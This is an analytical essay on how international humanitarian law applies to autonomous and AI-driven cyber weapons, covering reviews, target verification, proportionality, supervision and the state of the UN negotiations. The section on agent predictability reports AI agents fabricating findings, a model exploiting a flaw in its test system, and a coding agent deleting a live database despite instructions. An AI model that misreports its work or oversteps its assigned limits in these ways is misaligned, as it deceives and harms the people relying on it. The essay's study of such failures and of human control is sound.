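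Wood is right that most programs should not fail a review merely because they use machine learning. But the Protocol prohibits the use of means that nobody can direct or whose effects nobody can limit, so the weapon's design matters as well as the user's choices. A reviewer could reasonably approve an agent with a fixed model for certain networks and tasks. The ICRC's conclusion is stronger for a self-propagating program that keeps learning after release, because tests of the original version may be a poor guide to how its later copies will select targets.

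### Updates and new reviews

Cyber weapons change often because a tool can stop working as soon as the enemy fixes the flaw it relies on. A full review of every new version would be impractical. The ICRC considers a new review necessary when a modification alters a weapon's function or effects. This includes changes caused by machine learning that affect how the weapon selects or engages targets.

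Under this standard, a change that lets the program infect another operating system would require a new review, because the program could then reach different civilian machines, but a change that only makes its files smaller would not. Replacing the language model inside an agent should also trigger a new review, even if the new model is better on average, because it may fail in different situations.

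Directive 3000.09 is a useful guide to when a weapon needs another review, although its 2023 version does not apply to cyber weapons. It requires officials to review a modified system again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those they approved. The Department of War's testing instruction leaves more to judgement, requiring developers and testers to report changes, including changes in the target environment, and recommend whether to test again. A cyber weapon can therefore need new tests even if its code has not changed, for instance because a military network has begun to carry civilian traffic.

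If software learns continuously, it is not obvious when a state should repeat the review. A state could disable learning before release and review each new version before fielding it. It could also let the program keep learning if it had good evidence that the learning could not affect target selection.

### How predictably agents behave

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which an agent carried out most of the operation, gives some evidence of how agents perform on real networks. Anthropic estimated that people intervened at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each intrusion. The agent frequently overstated its findings and sometimes fabricated them. For instance, it listed login details that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery.

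The hackers could check a false finding and discard it, but in an attack, a similar error might be discovered only after the damage. If an agent wrongly reported that a server belonged to an air-defence unit and then wiped it, checking the report afterwards would not restore the data. The campaign is still imperfect evidence about military agents, because the hackers were misusing a commercial coding tool that nobody had tested as a weapon, and newer models are more capable.

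Agents have also gone outside their assigned limits. OpenAI's 2024 system card for o1, an early reasoning model, describes a hacking test in which the computer that the model was supposed to attack had failed to start. The model found a configuration mistake in the surrounding test system and used it to get the answer. In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted a live database despite instructions to make no changes. These cases show that written instructions are not a reliable boundary, although they don't show how often current agents do such things.

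A review would need failure rates from many runs on realistic copies of the target network. Suppose an agent stays within its assigned network in all of 300 independent tests. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 percent. At that rate, a military that used the agent 1,000 times should expect about ten failures. The reviewer also needs to know how bad a failure could be, since it might affect a single idle laptop or spread through a hospital group.

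Even that calculation depends on the test network resembling the real one. Attackers often know only part of an enemy's systems, and the enemy may change them or plant false information to mislead an agent. Good test results therefore support approving the agent for networks like those in the tests, but give much less support for approving it for networks nobody has mapped.

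## Planning and supervising an attack

A legal review settles whether a state may use a weapon, but each attack then needs its own decision. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* restates the duties in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I for commanders who attack by cyber means. They cover constant care (Rule 114), target verification (Rule 115), the choice of weapon and target (Rules 116 and 118), proportionality (Rules 113 and 117), cancelling or suspending an attack (Rule 119), and warnings (Rule 120). The same duties apply to autonomous software as to a missile, but a commander who won't be steering the software must fulfil most of them before releasing it.

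Suppose an air force wants to disable 40 enemy servers that process radar data, so that its aircraft can pass safely. The servers share a link with a hospital group's network of 5,000 machines. The air force has a program that stops a server from working until someone reinstalls its software. Assume this counts as damage, as France and the ICRC would hold.

### Verifying the targets

The planners must do everything feasible to check that each of the 40 servers is a military objective. Approving "the air-defence network" as a single target would be risky, because an attack is indiscriminate if it treats separate military objectives located among civilian objects as one. Michael Schmitt, who directed the Tallinn Manual project, pointed out in 2017 that an attacker can use cyber tools to make these checks, for example by exploring a network before striking it.

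The planners then have to turn their list into something the program can recognise, such as a network address or the version of the radar software. Any such marker can mislead, because the enemy may reassign the address or a civilian airport may run the same software. Requiring several markers to match reduces the risk, but someone still has to decide what the program does when only three out of four match. Under the Tallinn experts' reading, an object normally used for civilian purposes is presumed civilian if the doubt would make a reasonable commander hesitate. The program replaces that judgement with a threshold for how many markers must match, so the commander should approve the threshold rather than leave it to a programmer.

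Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, argues that mapping the enemy's network in advance is a duty wherever feasible, even if it requires espionage, because an autonomous agent is otherwise "flying blind". He also wants states to use several different recognition methods that check one another. An enemy might alter unused parts of its code to make a military network look civilian to one model, but fooling two models built differently is harder.

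This would help with the 40 servers unless the models share the same mistake. If they all rely on a map that is a month out of date, they may select the same wrong target. Margulies acknowledges that his proposals go beyond existing law in places. The law already requires attackers to gather reasonably available information before an attack, but a general duty to spy is much more contestable.

### Choosing the means

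An attacker must choose the means that harm civilians least, as long as this does not sacrifice military advantage, so the law can require the use of a cyber tool. Schmitt gives the example of a commander who wants to stop military supplies from arriving by sea. Bombing the port could cut off civilians' food and endanger people living nearby. Disrupting the computers that control the unloading of military cargo might achieve the same result with much less harm.

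In the air-defence example, suppose that bombing the servers would probably kill ten civilians in neighbouring flats. Tests suggest that the program has a 2 percent chance of crossing the link. If it did, it would disable the whole hospital network and about 20 patients would die. That is an average of 0.4 deaths, far fewer than ten. If the program would keep the servers down long enough for the aircraft to pass, the commander would struggle to justify the bomb.

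The comparison changes if the air force needs the servers out of action for months, since the enemy could reinstall them within a day. The program may also be less reliable than the bomb. Margulies notes that feasibility also depends on the value of saving a weapon for later and the disadvantage of revealing it to an adversary. This matters for cyber tools because the enemy can fix the flaw they exploit. These are legitimate reasons to choose the bomb, but a commander who could always cite them would never have to use the less harmful weapon. They should count for less as the difference in expected deaths grows.

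The planners should also ask whether they can block the link to the hospital during the attack, or use a version of the program that cannot spread. They might warn the hospital group so that it can disconnect, but Rule 120 does not require a warning that would give the enemy time to defend itself, as this one probably would.

### Weighing the harm

Suppose the air force also has an adaptive tool, which finds its own way through the network. It is more likely to reach all 40 servers, but the testers can only put its chance of crossing into the hospital network at between 1 and 30 percent.

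| Tool | Chance of crossing | Hospital machines disabled, on average | Hospital machines disabled if it crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | 2% | 100 | 5,000 |
| Adaptive tool, lowest estimate | 1% | 50 | 5,000 |
| Adaptive tool, highest estimate | 30% | 1,500 | 5,000 |

The law sets no ratio between hospital machines and air-defence servers, so none of these figures is lawful or unlawful on its own. Whether the harm is excessive depends on what the attack would achieve. Disabling the servers offers less military advantage if it protects one reconnaissance flight than if it protects an operation that hundreds of lives depend on.

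The average also doesn't show the worst case. The fixed program will disable no hospital machines about 98 times in 100 and all 5,000 the other two times, for an average of 100. A program certain to disable 100 office computers would have the same average but would probably kill nobody. A planner therefore needs to consider how likely the worst outcome is and how many people it would hurt, as well as the product of the two.

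Once testers have measured a 2 percent chance of harm to the hospital, the calculation should include that risk, although a lawyer might object that nobody "expects" something so unlikely. Schmitt describes the relevant harm as what the people involved anticipated or should reasonably have anticipated, and a commander who has read the test report has anticipated a small chance of harm to the hospital.

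The adaptive tool may have a 30 percent chance of shutting down the hospitals, and the commander is not entitled to choose the 1 percent estimate just because it makes the attack look proportionate. The commander could sensibly test the tool on a better copy of the network, find out how the link works, or use the fixed program. If the fixed program would give a similar military advantage, Rule 116 supports using it unless better evidence shows that the adaptive tool is safer.

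Foreseeable indirect effects count too, as Schmitt notes, but mere inconvenience, such as an interruption to civilian email, does not.

Repairs can reduce the expected harm. Margulies proposes that states supply a patch for civilian systems they damage by accident, through a neutral intermediary if the two sides will not deal directly. If the air force had a tested fix that could restore the hospital network within an hour, it could expect fewer deaths. But it would still have to count the patients who would die during that hour, and it would need reason to believe that an enemy hospital would install software from the people who had just attacked it. Margulies considers repairs the least feasible of his proposals.

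### When a target changes during the attack

Suppose the commander approves the fixed program and sets it to act six hours after it enters the network. In the fourth hour, a hospital loses its own server room and moves its medication records onto one of the 40 servers.

If that server still processes radar data, it remains a military objective but is now a dual-use object, so the commander has to weigh the harm to patients again. If the air-defence unit has moved its work elsewhere, the server is probably no longer a military objective and the attack on it must stop. Article 58 of Additional Protocol I requires the enemy to keep civilians and civilian objects away from military objectives as far as feasible, but the attacker would still be bound by the rules if the enemy failed to do so.

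The program may have no way to notice the change. It checks for the radar software, finds it, and proceeds. An AI agent might come across the medication records, but it would stop only if it recognised their importance and its developers had designed it to stop in such cases. The commander might learn of the move from an intercepted message or a news report, but that would not help if the program could not receive an order to abort.

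Article 57 requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended if it "becomes apparent" that the attack would be unlawful. The Tallinn experts understood the duty of constant care to require awareness of the situation throughout an operation. It is therefore hard to argue that a commander can avoid the duty to cancel or suspend by cutting off all contact with the weapon so that nothing becomes apparent.

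How much control a commander has depends on the program's design. The program could send a report and wait for approval before it disables anything. If communicating with its operators would expose it, it could check again what each server is doing, skip any server whose use has changed, and delete itself after a fixed time. The air force could also insert it later, cutting the time between the last human check and the effect from six hours to ten minutes. Once the program starts disabling servers, it may finish in seconds, too quickly for a commander to cancel much of the attack.

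### Whether judgement before launch is enough

The main dispute is whether a commander can satisfy these duties entirely before releasing the weapon. Those who think so can point out that armies use many weapons they cannot recall, such as artillery shells, and nobody regards a shell as unlawful for that reason. The rules apply to the people who plan and decide, and those people can approve a list of targets, calculate the expected harm and build their conclusions into the code. A time limit and an automatic shutdown keep the software from acting long after the facts have changed. Stuxnet had limits of this kind, which suggests the approach is technically possible.

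The comparison with an artillery shell is weaker for software that waits before acting or moves between machines. A shell lands within minutes, roughly where its crew aimed it, whereas such a program may act days later on a machine its users have never seen. The original approval becomes less reliable as the delay grows and the network changes.

A stricter view treats precautions as a matter of due diligence, meaning that a state must make every reasonable effort to prevent a harm. Its supporters accept that software could comply without real-time control, but only in a narrow set of circumstances:

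- A commander has approved a target that technical data can identify easily.
- The target has no connection to civilian infrastructure, and its surroundings are stable enough to rule out harm to civilians.
- The software behaves predictably and stops if there is doubt.

Because military and civilian users share so much infrastructure, few real attacks would meet these conditions. In other attacks, people should keep varying degrees of control while the software runs. A planned attack by a fixed program might need someone available to resolve doubts and update the assessment of harm. Adaptive software would need continuous oversight. So would a defensive system that strikes back by itself, because nobody has approved its targets beforehand. On this argument, though, due diligence requires supervision only when it would reduce the risk.

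On this view, the attack on the 40 servers would need supervision because they are linked to the hospitals. That seems right, although the demand to rule out civilian harm is stricter than the treaty, which permits incidental harm that is not excessive. No rule in Article 57 mentions real-time control either. The requirement to take feasible precautions is a better legal basis for supervision. If a person could watch the program and stop it with little military disadvantage, and this would probably save patients, the commander must arrange it. If the program has to work silently inside a closed network, supervision may not be feasible. The commander must then decide whether the limits in the code are good enough, and call off the attack if they are not.

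The ICRC's 2019 paper *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* examines technical aspects of human control, including supervision, predictability, and limits on a system's task and environment. Limits on the task work well for software, since developers can restrict a program to certain commands and machines. Limits on the environment work if the network is physically isolated, but they are less dependable if the boundary is a setting that the software or the enemy could change.

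Predictability is easier to carry over to fixed code than to agents. Supervision is the hardest to carry over to cyber weapons. According to the paper, a supervisor needs to understand the situation and have the time and means to intervene. An operator watching a program move between hundreds of computers may have none of these, even though a person watching a robot in a field may have them all.

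### Speed and reliance on the machine

In November 2025 the US Army Cyber Institute and the Netherlands Defence Academy held a workshop on AI in cyber operations. Klaudia Klonowska's account of it, the Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026), says that what a commander can feasibly check depends on the time available, so in a fast operation it may sometimes be reasonable to act on an AI system's output without verifying it. But it also describes the risk of automation bias, where people may skip verification even when they have time because they have grown used to trusting the machine.

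The argument that cyber operations move too fast for people to supervise is strongest in defence, where an enemy may wreck a network within seconds. Margulies starts from that problem, which is why he wants states to map networks before they need to respond. The argument is much weaker for a planned attack. The air force in the example chose when to release its program and could have set aside an hour for checks. A commander who picks a tool that acts too quickly for anyone to supervise should not be able to treat its speed as beyond their control.

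A commander with more time may still not learn more about an AI tool. The workshop's participants feared that a commander who sought further information might be unable to get it, because the available tests are limited. An enemy may also have tampered with the tool without anyone noticing. The commander could ask an engineer who has been monitoring the tool's performance, but the engineer might have no better evidence. A human approval step may therefore not solve the problem. For example, an operator who approves 40 targets in 40 seconds from the agent's own summaries adds very little to the agent's judgement.

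Margulies's last proposal is a review after each operation, with civilian engineers and enough independence to criticise the commanders. The reviewers would change the agent's inputs one at a time to find out which one caused a mistake. Their findings would come too late for the people the mistake had harmed, but would affect what a commander could reasonably expect in later operations. For example, if an agent had already crossed a network link to a hospital, its users could hardly claim that a second crossing was unforeseeable.

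### Responsibility for mistakes

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders, so it would still be responsible for an attack in which its software strayed from its instructions. Criminal responsibility is narrower. A commander who knowingly uses software to attack a hospital can be guilty of a war crime, while one who made a reasonable mistake usually is not. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, in a 2020 article that also appears in Liivoja and Väljataga's book, examine command responsibility, under which superiors can be liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. The doctrine is hard to apply if the software is treated as the subordinate, because a program cannot form a criminal intention and there is no point in punishing it. It applies more naturally to a general who knew that a cyber unit was releasing software unlawfully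 and did nothing. The hardest case is a serious error to which several people contributed, none of whom had the knowledge or intent that a crime requires. The state may then be responsible for a violation for which no individual is criminally liable.

### Whether states want new rules

In July 2026 the ICRC asked states to consider whether existing law gives enough protection against increasingly autonomous cyber capabilities, or whether "additional limits are needed". Its working paper says that some AI tools can now carry out complex tasks at every stage of a cyber operation, and that state operators and civilian hackers are using AI. The ICRC put the question to the UN's Global Mechanism, a forum on the security of digital technologies, and did not propose an answer.

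The UN talks on autonomous weapons are held separately, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair of the group of government experts later told delegates that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The draft that ThePrint described in March called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", wording that allows different amounts of supervision.

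In November the convention's review conference considered what to do with that work, and a majority initially backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. The proposal shrank over the final night, until Russia's objections removed both the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions", according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts will report back in 2028, and the result could be binding or optional, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. Because every decision needs consensus, any one state can block a binding text.

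The instrument will probably not deal with cyber weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft from last December, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons joined to other technology in a single working system that can find, choose and attack a target by itself. This description neither mentions nor excludes software. A state could argue that malware is itself a weapon and so falls within the definition. Another could reply that a program needs a separate weapon to be part of such a system, or that software for disabling servers is not lethal. In August, the ICRC (2026) urged states to keep the definition in the experts' draft report and not to narrow it, but keeping it would not settle whether it covers malware.

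In a summary of its August paper, the ICRC (2026) also recommends allowing autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature. If states extended this limit to software, the 40 air-defence servers would probably qualify as targets, at least if the enemy built them for air defence. A commercial server that the enemy air force merely rents would not, since it is a military objective only because of its use. A commander could therefore no longer send autonomous software against it, even if the attack met every existing rule.
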